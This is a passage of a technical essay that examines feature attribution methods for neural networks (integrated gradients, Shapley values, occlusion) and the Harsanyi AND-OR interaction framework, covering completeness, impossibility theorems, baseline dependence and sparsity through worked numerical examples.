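Here F is the score as a function of the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the path from baseline to input is the photograph gradually brightening from black. At each small step, the change in the score is the sum over pixels of each pixel's gradient times its change in brightness. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the score, so the attributions are complete.

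Sundararajan and colleagues state this for any continuous score that is differentiable almost everywhere, but that condition is slightly too weak. The function max(x1, x2) meets it, yet has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so software has to substitute a conventional value there.

Integrated gradients is based on two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable and have different scores, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. This follows from completeness, since the variable must account for the entire difference in score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same score on every input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients also satisfies the linearity and dummy axioms, as does the same calculation along any other path from the baseline to the input. Among single paths, only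 the straight one always treats symmetric variables equally.

Averages over several paths can satisfy these axioms too, and the Shapley value is such an average. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can therefore both be complete and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two variables, min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zero and an input of x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, which scores 1. Integrated gradients credits all of the score to x1, because x1 is the smaller variable throughout the path, so only it affects the score. The Shapley value gives each variable ½, because the score stays at zero until both variables have changed from the baseline to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but they see a practical advantage in integrated gradients. It needs between 20 and 300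 runs of the network, while the Shapley value for an image of 100 by 100 pixels is an average over the 10,000! orders in which the pixels can be added.

Several other methods are complete. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, so its attributions sum to the score minus the average baseline score. DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, was also designed to be complete. But both DeepLIFT and a similar method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), break implementation invariance.

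Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The two scan networks give the same scores, but only one uses the marker to infer the hospital. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance must explain them identically, so it can't help someone who wants to know which network infers the hospital.

### Three networks with the same attributions

An explanation can satisfy completeness and still not show even how a network responds to masking. Suppose three networks score chest scans. Let x1 be 1 if the hospital's marker is visible and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if a cloudy patch in the lung is visible and 0 if not. Both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the scan being explained.

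| The network | Score | With both | With only one | Shapley value and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds the two signs | x1 + x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| needs both signs | 2·x1·x2 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| needs either sign | 2(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

The Shapley value averages what the marker adds over the two possible orders. In the second network, the marker adds nothing if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages to 1. In the third, it adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which also averages to 1. Integrated gradients raises both variables together from 0 to 1, so both equal α along the path. The gradient for the marker is 1 in the first network, 2α in the second and 2 − 2α in the third, and all three average to 1.

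If a hospital didn't stamp its scans with the marker, the first network's score would fall by half, the second's would fall to zero and the third's would not change. The attributions are identical for all three networks and add up correctly to the score, but they don't show which of these would happen.

Occlusion, which deletes each variable in turn, distinguishes the three networks. It gives each variable 1 in the first network, 2 in the second and 0 in the third. These attributions sum to 2, 4 and 0, so occlusion is not complete, but here it is more informative than the two complete methods. However, a reader might wrongly take the zeros for the third network to mean that neither sign mattered.

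No method that gives one number per variable can completely avoid this problem. With two variables and a known baseline score, three other scores can vary freely, and two attributions aren't enough to represent all three. With ten patches, there are 1,023 such scores but only ten attributions. Ten numbers are enough if each variable's effect stays the same regardless of which others are masked. Otherwise, different patterns of scores must share the same attributions.

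### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about this kind of ambiguity in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, first circulated in 2022. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. They use "linear" in a narrower sense than the axiom above. If a score is a sum of functions of one variable each, then each variable's attribution must be what its own function would give it.

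They assume that a user reads the attributions to predict the network's behaviour, such as whether the score would rise or fall if one variable increased slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant may see a positive attribution for income and conclude that earning more would help.

An invented example shows why this can be wrong. Suppose income has a baseline of 0 and the applicant's income is 2. In network A, the part of the score that depends on income rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. In network B, it rises from 0 to 1.5 at an income of 1, then falls to 1 at an income of 2 and keeps falling. The rest of the score is the same in both networks and does not depend on income. Linearity lets us consider income separately, and completeness then forces its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both networks. But a small raise would increase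 the applicant's score in network A and lower it in network B.

Any rule for predicting the direction from the attributions must predict a rise equally often for both networks, because their attributions are the same. If it predicts a rise 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time about A and 20% of the time about B. The two rates always sum to 100%, as they would if the predictions were made by flipping a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better total over the whole class of networks.

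The proof requires that class to be rich enough to include networks like both A and B. This is easy to satisfy, because two hidden units are enough to produce the bend in B. If the user knew that the score was a straight line in every variable, the attribution would answer the question perfectly, because an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 would mean a slope of ½. The proof also requires that the user have no information except the attributions, and that the change in question be too small to reach the bend. If the applicant asked about income falling all the way to the baseline, the attribution of 1 would give the right answer for both networks.

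The result is about the worst case, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues say that these methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing", which leaves open how often trained networks behave like B. They apply the result to predicting small changes, identifying features that a network relies on by mistake, and advising people how to change a decision. They recommend deciding on the question first and then testing it directly on the network. For the loan, that means raising the applicant's income slightly and running the network again.

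A full list of scores on masked inputs would distinguish the three scan networks from one another, but it would not show the bend in B. Masking sets income to either 2 or 0, and A and B give the same score at both values.

### Do attributions answer a narrower question?

A defender of attributions can reply that they were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines attribution as the "narrow problem" of decomposing one prediction into contributions from its features, and separates it from the causal question of what would happen if someone changed a feature. On this view, "income accounts for 1 of the score, compared with the baseline" is true of both loan networks, and the theorem shows that users draw the wrong conclusion from it.

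This defence succeeds, but it gives up much of what people want from an explanation. It is most convincing when someone needs the score divided into parts. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a network that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may want to see how the full amount breaks down. They also point out that integrated gradients matches a method economists use to share the cost of a project among its participants. Completeness is essential there because the whole cost has to be paid. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will work without the marker doesn't need the score divided.

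The theorem is about what integrated gradients and SHAP can't do because they satisfy completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Other impossibility results concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It calls this result bleaker than Bilodeau and colleagues', which relies on functions with many bends. It also says their paper offers no clear way forward, though running the network again is one way. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead.

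*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. "Complete" here means that the ranking places one of every two features above the other, not that the parts add up to the score. If age and years of employment are almost interchangeable in the data, one trained network may rely mainly on age and an equally accurate one on employment. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each network, so it would not be stable. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof. The result limits what anyone can say about all the networks that fit some data, but it leaves open whether an explanation of one particular network's score can be faithful.

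Adding axioms does not settle the matter either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods that satisfy Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms tend to give similar attributions. These findings can both be true if much of the disagreement comes from methods that break the axioms. Even so, agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree perfectly on the three scan networks, yet neither distinguishes one network from another.

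### Fourteen ways to divide the same effects

Deng and colleagues, whose co-authors include Quanshi Zhang, explain where the disagreements come from. They expand the score around the baseline as a Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of products of its variables, and then group the terms by the variables they contain:

v(x) = v(b) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

Here v(b) is the baseline score, ψ(i) is the effect of variable i alone, and J(S) is the interaction, or joint effect, of a set S of two or more variables. Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen attribution methods, invented for different reasons, all amount to assigning each variable some fraction of each of these effects.

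Their example is a network that recognises a study room. Its score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is masked. With all three objects present, the score is 5. The book has an effect of 3 by itself, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2.

The Shapley value rewrites as

a_i = ψ(i) + Σ J(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets that contain i. The reason is easy to see from the orders of unmasking. The joint effect of 2 appears only when the last of the three objects does, and each object is last in a third of the orders. The book therefore gets 3 + 2/3, and the desk and the lamp get 2/3 each, for a total of 5. Occlusion gives the *whole* joint effect to every member of the set, because masking any one of them removes all of it. The book then gets 5 and the others 2 each, for a total of 9.

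Integrated gradients divides a joint effect among the variables in proportion to their exponents. If the effect is x1²·x2·x3², measured from a baseline of zero, x1 and x3 get two fifths each and x2 gets one fifth. The Shapley value gives each a third, and both divisions add up to the whole effect.

The same formula explains the scan networks' results. When the network adds the two signs, each has an effect of 1 and there is no joint effect. When it needs both, neither has an effect alone and the joint effect is 2. When either is enough, each has an effect of 2 and the joint effect is −2, because the second sign adds nothing once the first is present. Giving each sign half of the joint effect produces 1 + 0, 0 + 1 and 2 − 1. These totals are equal only because the division mixes individual and joint effects.

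Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division. It should cover nearly all of the terms in the expansion, assign each effect only to the variables involved in it, and distribute each effect exactly once. The Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients and three relatives of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Gradient × input, which multiplies each variable by its gradient, fully distributes the effects it covers but fails the first principle because it ignores all the higher-order terms. Two older methods that pass attributions backwards, Deep Taylor and a version of LRP, fail the second principle because they credit some variables with joint effects they had no part in. Occlusion fails the third because it distributes a joint effect several times.

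These principles describe a sound way to divide up a score, but they reject occlusion for the same feature that let it distinguish the scan networks. Deng and colleagues say that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal. In their experiments, though, methods that satisfied all three usually predicted the effects of altering an image better, and on average they located objects in photographs slightly better.

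They also checked the rewritten formulas for seven of the methods on models trained to read handwritten digits. On small networks, the formulas came within 3% of the attributions the methods produced, using only the first two orders of the expansion. This is a mild test because the baseline was the input with random noise added, and if the noise was small, the omitted terms would have been small too. The networks also used smooth activation functions, because the Taylor expansion does not apply to ReLU networks, whose scores have sharp bends. For most of the methods that work backwards, the formulas describe only one step from a layer to the previous one, so they do not show how those methods divide the score of a whole deep network. The exception is another version of LRP, LRP-ε, which on a ReLU network gives the same attributions as gradient × input.

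### From single variables to sets

The freedom to choose a division matters most when the person giving the explanation has something to hide. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg made this point about companies that refuse loans. A lender may not want applicants to know the real reason for a refusal, and available methods give such different explanations that it can pick one that is faithful by some definition but still hides that reason. Von Luxburg therefore saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations when the two sides' interests conflict.

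One response is to stop assigning joint effects to single variables. Bordt and von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley values, which explain a score by the effects of sets of up to n variables, where the user chooses n. Setting n = 1 gives ordinary Shapley values, n = 2 adds effects for pairs, n = 3 adds effects for triples, and so on. The effects still add up to the score for any n.

For the scan networks, n = 2 is enough to recover the difference. The explanation now consists of two individual effects and a joint effect, which are 1, 1 and 0 for the first network, 0, 0 and 2 for the second, and 2, 2 and −2 for the third. A reader can use these numbers to work out what will happen when the marker is missing.

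As Jessica describes it, Bordt and von Luxburg's main theorem connects n-Shapley values to generalized additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up separate functions of the inputs and which people usually regard as interpretable. If n, the limit on how many variables a joint effect can include, is at least the size of the largest set of variables that interact in the network, the n-Shapley values recover the network's score exactly as a sum of individual and joint effects.

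If the limit is too low, a complete explanation can still report effects that the network doesn't have. In the study room, three objects interact. With n = 2, the book gets about 2.67, the desk and the lamp get −0.33 each, and each of the three pairs gets 1. These sum to 5, so the explanation is complete, but a desk has no effect on this network either alone or with just a lamp. With n = 3, the explanation again gives 3 to the book and 2 to the joint effect of all three objects.

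According to Jessica, von Luxburg's conclusion was pessimistic. The guarantee works well for simple models, which hardly need explaining. In a deep network, large sets of inputs may interact, so an exact explanation could need a number for every set. A low limit on the size of the sets shortens the list, but each number is then an average over an enormous number of combinations. Even for a picture divided into ten patches, a limit of two patches per set gives 55 numbers, and a limit of ten gives 1,023. A person could use the longer list only if most of its numbers were close to zero.

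## Can an explanation match the score on every masked version of an input?

An explanation that assigns a number to every set of variables can reproduce the network's score on every masked version of an input, as well as on the full input. The Shanghai school uses this as its test of faithfulness. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) call a set of interactions faithful if and only if their effects reproduce the score on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n variables. For a picture divided into ten patches, this means satisfying 1,024 equations, whereas completeness requires only one.

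### The negation in "not good"

Suppose a network scores how favourable a phrase is, and the four versions of "not good" have these scores:

| Unmasked | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| both words | −1.5 |

The Shapley values are −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". They add up to −1.5, as completeness requires, but they don't match the scores on the masked versions. They imply that "good" alone should score 0.5, but it scores 2.

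The school uses a different quantity, the Harsanyi interaction, which gives every non-empty set S of variables an effect:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(x_T)

The sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself, and x_T is the input with only the variables in T unmasked. A score gets a plus sign if T lacks an even number of the variables in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For the phrase, this gives:

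- I(not) = −0.5 − 0 = −0.5
- I(good) = 2 − 0 = 2
- I(not, good) = −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3

The −3 represents the negation. Without it, the two words would add up to a favourable 1.5. Comparing the effect of "good" in each context gives the same number. "Good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is masked but lowers it by 1, from −0.5 to −1.5, when "not" is visible, a difference of −3. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prove that this works for sets of any size. When a variable is added to a set, the larger set's interaction equals the original set's effect with that variable present minus its effect with the variable masked.

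Each effect is added to the score only when every variable in its set is unmasked, so researchers in this school call it an AND interaction. Masking "not" therefore removes both the −0.5 and the −3, and the score rises from −1.5 to 2, matching the table.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the formula in a 1963 game theory paper on bargaining. In game theory, v is what a group of players can earn together, and a group's "dividend" is its earnings minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. If two traders earn 3 and 4 alone and 10 together, their joint dividend is 3. The negation disappears from the Shapley values because they split its dividend of −3 equally between "not" and "good".

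### Why the effects always match

The property that Li and Zhang demand, universal matching, is

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ I(T)

for every set S, where x_∅ is the fully masked input and the sum runs over the non-empty sets T contained in S.

To prove this, we treat the baseline score v(x_∅) as the effect of the empty set and replace every I(T) with its definition. The right-hand side becomes a sum of scores with plus and minus signs. For any proper subset L of S, the score v(x_L) appears once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S. We pick a variable i that is in S but not in L, and pair the sets T that differ only in whether they contain i. The sizes in each pair differ by one, so the two copies of v(x_L) have opposite signs and cancel. Only v(x_S) remains, because it appears just once, in I(S), with a plus sign.

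In "not good", for example, I(good) adds the score of 2 for "good" and I(not, good) subtracts it, so it cancels out of the total for the whole phrase.

Ren, Li and colleagues prove the same result with binomial coefficients, and also prove that no other set of AND effects would match. The baseline score and the scores with one variable unmasked determine the effects of single variables. Those effects and the scores with two variables unmasked then determine the effects of pairs, and so on for larger sets. The uniqueness depends on the assumption that an effect appears only when all the variables in its set are unmasked.

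They also compared their interactions with attributions experimentally. For each masked input, they added up the effects or attributions of whatever was visible, subtracted the total from the network's score and squared the difference. On a network that judges the sentiment of film-review sentences, the average error was 15.8 for the Shapley value, 65.9 for occlusion and about 0.0000000000014 for the interactions. The theorem guarantees an error of zero for the interactions, so the last figure is the computer's rounding error. The comparison is slightly unfair to attributions because their formula, as printed, leaves out the baseline score. Even a complete method therefore shows an error on the unmasked input unless the baseline score is zero. Even with that corrected, attributions can't generally reproduce the scores on masked inputs, because there are too few of them.

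### Effects that need only one variable

AND interactions describe some networks clumsily. The chest scan network, for example, scores 2 if the hospital's marker or a cloudy patch is visible. Describing its score, 2(x1 + x2 − x1·x2), takes three AND effects: 2 for the marker, 2 for the patch and −2 for the pair. A reader could mistake the −2 for a sign that the two together count against pneumonia, when it only corrects for counting the same 2 twice.

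Li and Zhang therefore add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one variable in the set is unmasked. In their example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues give a visual example, in which either of two spotty regions on a dog is enough evidence of speckles.

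The formula for OR effects begins with the full input and masks variables, where the AND formula begins with the masked input and reveals them:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(x_{N∖T})

Here N∖T means all the variables except those in T. For the scan network, masking only the marker leaves the score at 2, so the marker's own OR effect is 2 − 2 = 0, and so is the patch's. The pair's OR effect is −(2 − 2 − 2 + 0) = 2, so this one effect replaces three AND effects.

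An OR interaction is also an AND interaction with the roles of masked and visible variables swapped. If an effect appears when at least one variable is visible, it disappears only when all of them are masked. Ren and colleagues show that swapping the input and the baseline turns the OR formula into the AND formula with its sign reversed. This lets them extend results about AND interactions to OR interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which applies the method to language models, gives the same argument.

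A real network presumably needs both types. Li and Zhang split the score on every masked input into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and compute AND effects from one part and OR effects from the other. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) gives the combined formula:

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ I_and(T) + Σ I_or(T)

The first sum runs over the non-empty subsets of S, and the second over the sets that share at least one variable with S.

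This equation holds however one splits the score. Li and Zhang write the parts as ½v + p and ½v − p, where p can be any number on each masked input. They choose p by minimizing the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. For the scan network, the absolute values of the AND effects add up to 6 and that of the single OR effect is 2, so the rule selects the OR effect.

### More than one perfect match

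Because the score can be split in different ways, the effects are no longer unique. The three accounts of "not good" below each reproduce all four scores exactly.

| Account | "not" | "good" | Both words (AND) | Either word (OR) | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | −0.5 | 2 | −3 | none | 5.5 |
| OR only | −3.5 | −1 | none | 3 | 7.5 |
| mixed | −2.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5.5 |

In the AND-only account, "good" has a favourable effect and "not" reverses it. The OR-only account gives "good" an unfavourable effect of its own and adds 3 when at least one of the words is present. In the mixed account, "good" has no effect of its own.

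Li and Zhang's rule excludes the OR-only account but doesn't distinguish between the other two, which have the same total size and number of effects. No split of these scores has a total below 5.5. Most people would choose the AND-only account because it agrees with how English works, but that makes it more plausible without showing that it is faithful. With more variables, the rule may select a single account. Even then, it selects the one with the smallest total, and a network doesn't necessarily work in the way that is shortest to write down.

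In practice, the school also relaxes the match. Li and Zhang allow the scores they explain to differ from the network's by up to 5% of the gap between its scores on the full and fully masked inputs, if this makes the effects sparser. For the invented dog picture, where the gap is 3.2, the limit is 0.16.

Some tolerance is reasonable because, as *Revisiting Generalization Power* warns, small noise in the network's output may strongly affect the interactions, especially those of high order. The interaction of ten patches adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If each score contained an independent random error of about 0.01, the interaction would typically be off by about 0.32, which is 32 times the error in a single score and more than three times the threshold of 0.096 at which an interaction in the dog picture would count as salient. The explanation would still match every score exactly, because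 the effects of other sets would absorb the errors, but some of the effects would describe only noise.

### What does a perfect match prove?

The proof of universal matching works for any list of 2^n numbers, whether or not they come from a network. Suppose someone rolls a die for each version of "not good" and gets 5 with both words masked, 1 with only "not" visible, 4 with only "good" visible, and 6 with both visible. The effects are −4 for "not", −1 for "good" and 6 for their interaction, and they match every roll. With both words visible, for example, 5 − 4 − 1 + 6 = 6. An explanation can therefore match a network with random weights just as well as a trained one.

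Universal matching is therefore an identity, true whatever the scores are. It can't be evidence about what a network has learned, because no network could fail the test. Ren, Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the match guarantees that their interactions encode the same logic as the network, and that people can use the interactions to predict its scores on masked inputs. But computing all the interactions requires already having those scores. With ten patches, the calculation converts 1,024 scores into 1,024 effects, and the scores can be recovered exactly from the effects.

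Rewriting the scores as a list of effects can still be useful. A reader has to do arithmetic to find the negation in the four scores of "not good", whereas the list shows it as −3. The list also shows what happens when particular variables are masked, at least for the chosen baseline values.

Ren, Li and colleagues tested their method on 100 formulas with known answers, such as x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6. They checked whether the largest interactions matched the terms of each formula. The overlap was 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index, an older way of assigning numbers to sets of variables. The uniqueness theorem also guarantees this result, because such a formula is already a sum of AND effects.

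They then trained two types of network to imitate ten rules built from ANDs and ORs, though the networks might have learned something else. The overlap was 0.97 for one type and 0.98 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the older index. This is evidence that the largest interactions correspond to patterns that a network was trained to use. But the networks were small and the rules used eight variables, so the cases were easy, as they usually are in tests with planted answers.

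### Li and Zhang's four requirements

The strongest statement of the objection comes from inside the school. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warn that the effect I(S) may be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right. They argue that if interactions represent concepts the network has learned, they should also meet four requirements:

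- A few interactions should be enough to account for the score on an input.
- The same interactions should recur in different inputs of the same category.
- Different networks trained for the same task should have similar interactions.
- An interaction should push the score in the same direction in most of the inputs of a category where it is salient.

Unlike matching, these requirements are not always met. If the scores for the masked versions of a ten-patch picture were random, most sets of patches would have sizeable effects, and a new random draw would produce different effects. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) likewise treat universal matching as only one of three properties that interactions need, alongside sparsity and transfer between inputs, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*.

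To find networks that would fail, Li and Zhang took a data set for inferring a person's indoor location from wifi signal strength and gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples. With many random labels, the networks' interactions recurred less often across inputs and pushed the score less consistently in one direction. Adding noise to the signals had similar effects. Yet, as they point out, the sum of the interactions still matched the score in these cases. The match was as good for networks that had memorised random labels as for those that had learned something general.

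The experiment also shows a problem with using these requirements to test faithfulness. A network that has memorised random labels may have few patterns that apply to more than one input, so a faithful account of it *should* find few. Poor transfer in that case reflects a flaw in the network and is no reason to doubt the interactions. The last three requirements depend on the quality of both the network and the explanation, much as a heat map's plausibility depends on whether the network works as people expect. Meeting them suggests that the interactions have picked up something regular, but a failure could be due to either the network or the explanation.

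Li and Zhang present experiments but say that a theoretical proof may not exist. They conclude that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

### The effects depend on the baseline value

Every masked score depends on what replaces the masked variables, so every interaction does too. Suppose we now replace masked words in "not good" with "very" instead of leaving them blank, and "very very" scores 0.5, "not very" −0.5 and "very good" 3. The unmasked phrase still scores −1.5. The effects are now −1 for "not", 2.5 for "good" and −3.5 for the pair, and they match the new scores exactly.

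The change can be much larger. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider a score that is the product of two terms. In a simple version, the score is (a − 2)(b − 3), so an input with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 1.

| Baseline values | Baseline score | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
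| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 |

With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the product zero, so the explanation is a single AND effect of 1. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the same function on the same input appears to have three effects, each larger in magnitude than the score. The Shapley values change from ½ each to −1 for a and 0 for b. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that for a product like this one, the number of effects can double with each variable whose baseline value is wrong.

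They describe two ways this can happen in a picture of a bird, where the forehead, eyes and beak together form a head. If masking only blurs the forehead, some of the head's effect survives, and the formula assigns it to the eyes and beak. If masking paints all three parts black, the black shapes may form a line that the network responds to as a new pattern.

To measure the problem, they masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. They then calculated the ratio of the total size of the interactions in the masked images to the total in the originals, after subtracting the amount that an image of pure noise would produce. A lower ratio means masking removed more of the original interactions and added fewer new ones.

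| Masked parts replaced by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| the average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| a blurred version | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| values that fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| learned baseline values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

None of the usual choices did well on both sets. Averages were the best of them on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10.

The last row is Ren, Zhou and colleagues' own solution. They define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest salient interactions, on the principle that the simplest account is likely to be the true one. Finding these values directly would require computing an exponential number of interactions. However, a wrong baseline value tends to break one high-order interaction into many low-order ones. They therefore adjust the baseline values to shrink a version of the Shapley value that is computed with only a few variables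 unmasked and takes less computation to estimate. They describe the method as approximate and call it "an engineering solution".

On 100 formulas with known baseline values of 0 or 1, the method came within 0.5 of the correct value for about 98% of the variables, compared with about half for random guessing. On formulas from earlier work, the figure was between 87% and 92%. But the tests define the correct baseline value as the one that switches a pattern off, which is also the idea behind the method. They show that the method can find such values, but they can't show that such a value represents the absence of a patch in a photograph. The low ratios in the table also result partly from the method's design, since it looks for baseline values that make interactions small.

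Ren, Li and colleagues also learn baseline values, and call this the "safest" way to make an explanation more concise, because changing a baseline value always leaves the mismatch at zero. For the same reason, the match can't be used to choose a baseline value or to show that one is wrong. To limit the effect of a poor choice, they keep each learned value within a tenth of a standard deviation of its starting point, usually the variable's average. They describe choosing an optimal baseline value as an open problem.

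Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), who are outside the school, take a similar view of the problem in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They point out that there are many ways to assign a value to a subset of the features, and only some take account of which inputs are realistic. For instance, v(x_T) could be the network's average score over all the realistic ways of filling in the masked patches. The interactions would still match these averages perfectly, because the proof works for any numbers, but they would explain an average over many pictures instead of the score on one masked picture.

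The school adjusts the baseline values, the split into AND and OR parts, and the tolerated error to make the interactions sparser, so some of the sparsity in its results could come from these adjustments. A fair comparison would be to apply the same adjustments to a network with random weights and measure how sparse its interactions become.

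## Can a small number of interactions account for the score?

A picture divided into twelve patches has 4,096 possible sets of patches. Listing an effect for each set explains nothing, because the list is as long as the table of scores it came from. The Shanghai school's case therefore depends on sparsity, the claim that nearly all of these effects are close to zero. The effects would match the scores whatever numbers the scores were, but they would not always be sparse, so we learn something about a network when we find that its effects are.

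### A theorem with three conditions

Ren, Gao and colleagues proved that interactions are sparse if the score responds to masking in an orderly way. Let ū(m) be the average rise in the score above its baseline when exactly m of the n variables are visible. Their conditions are:

1. No interaction involves too many variables. For some M below n, I(S) = 0 whenever S has more than M members.
2. On average, the score doesn't fall as more of the input becomes visible. If m′ ≤ m, then ū(m′) ≤ ū(m).
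3. Masking doesn't make the score collapse. For some positive number p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p × ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

If p is 1, for example, half of the patches must on average produce at least half of the full rise. If p is 2, they need to produce only a quarter of it. The condition is very weak when p is large, so the theorem is useful only for networks with a small p.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions of order k with an effect of at least τ can't exceed roughly

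ū(1) × n^(p+δ) / (τ × |η|)

Here δ is a correction from the proof, and η is the sum of all order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. η is close to zero when positive and negative effects cancel. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. Ren, Zheng and colleagues give the whole exponent as 1.9 to 2.2 in practice. Ignoring the other factors, that gives about 80 to 160 interactions for ten variables, out of 1,024 possible sets, and about 110 to 240 for twelve.

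The proof starts from universal matching. When m random variables are visible, an interaction of order k contributes only if all of its k variables are among them. The probability of this is C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. If A(k) is the sum of all order-k effects, then

ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] × A(k)

for every m from M to n, with k running from 1 to M. Conditions 2 and 3 keep each ū(m) between 0 and m^p × ū(1). Ren, Gao and colleagues show that the sums A(k) can't all disappear from these averages, which lets them turn limits on the averages into limits on the sums. The last step goes from a sum to a count. If the effects of all pairs are positive and add up to 2, at most 20 of them can be as large as 0.1.

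Cancellation weakens that last step. If the pairs' effects still add up to 2 but nine tenths of their total size cancels, as many as 200 pairs could reach 0.1. Ten patches form only 45 pairs, so the limit would rule nothing out. The conditions also don't set a fixed limit on δ, because its limit depends on a number λ. The proof shows that λ is nonzero, but it could be tiny, and δ could then be large. Both η and λ depend on the interactions, so a researcher has to compute the interactions before knowing how many the theorem allows.

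The theorem also limits the number of large effects but not the sum of the small ones. If a ten-patch picture had 50 salient interactions and each of the other 973 had an effect of 0.01, the small effects would add 9.73 to the score. Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero, because it would be unrealistic for hundreds of added and subtracted scores to leave a tiny remainder. The effects did fall steeply towards zero in the networks they measured, but this does not follow from the three conditions.

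### Scores with no short description

Parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, breaks all three conditions. Suppose a score is 1 when an odd number of patches is visible and −1 when the number is even. Showing one patch raises the score from −1 to 1, so each patch has an effect of 2. A pair's effect is −1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −4, a triple's is 8, and a set of k patches has an effect of size 2^k. With ten patches, all 1,023 effects are nonzero, and the largest in size is −1,024, although the score is always −1 or 1.

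Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They consider parity atypical of classification because every digit matters and no smaller pattern helps. That is fair for tasks like recognizing dogs in photographs, but language models are sometimes given tasks like parity, for instance when a user asks whether a list has an odd number of entries.

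Sparsity also depends on which kinds of effect an explanation may use. Suppose a network recognises the sky from any one of ten blue patches, and its score rises by 2 when at least one is visible. A single OR effect describes this completely. An explanation limited to AND effects needs an effect of 2 or −2 for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of patches. Ren, Gao and colleagues accept this as an exception to their theorem. They suggest treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it before counting the remaining effects.

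### An apparent conflict with earlier work

The first condition, that the network encodes no interactions above order M, seems to contradict the group's own research. In 2021, Deng and other members of the group reported that networks readily encode very simple and very complex interactions but have difficulty encoding those in between.

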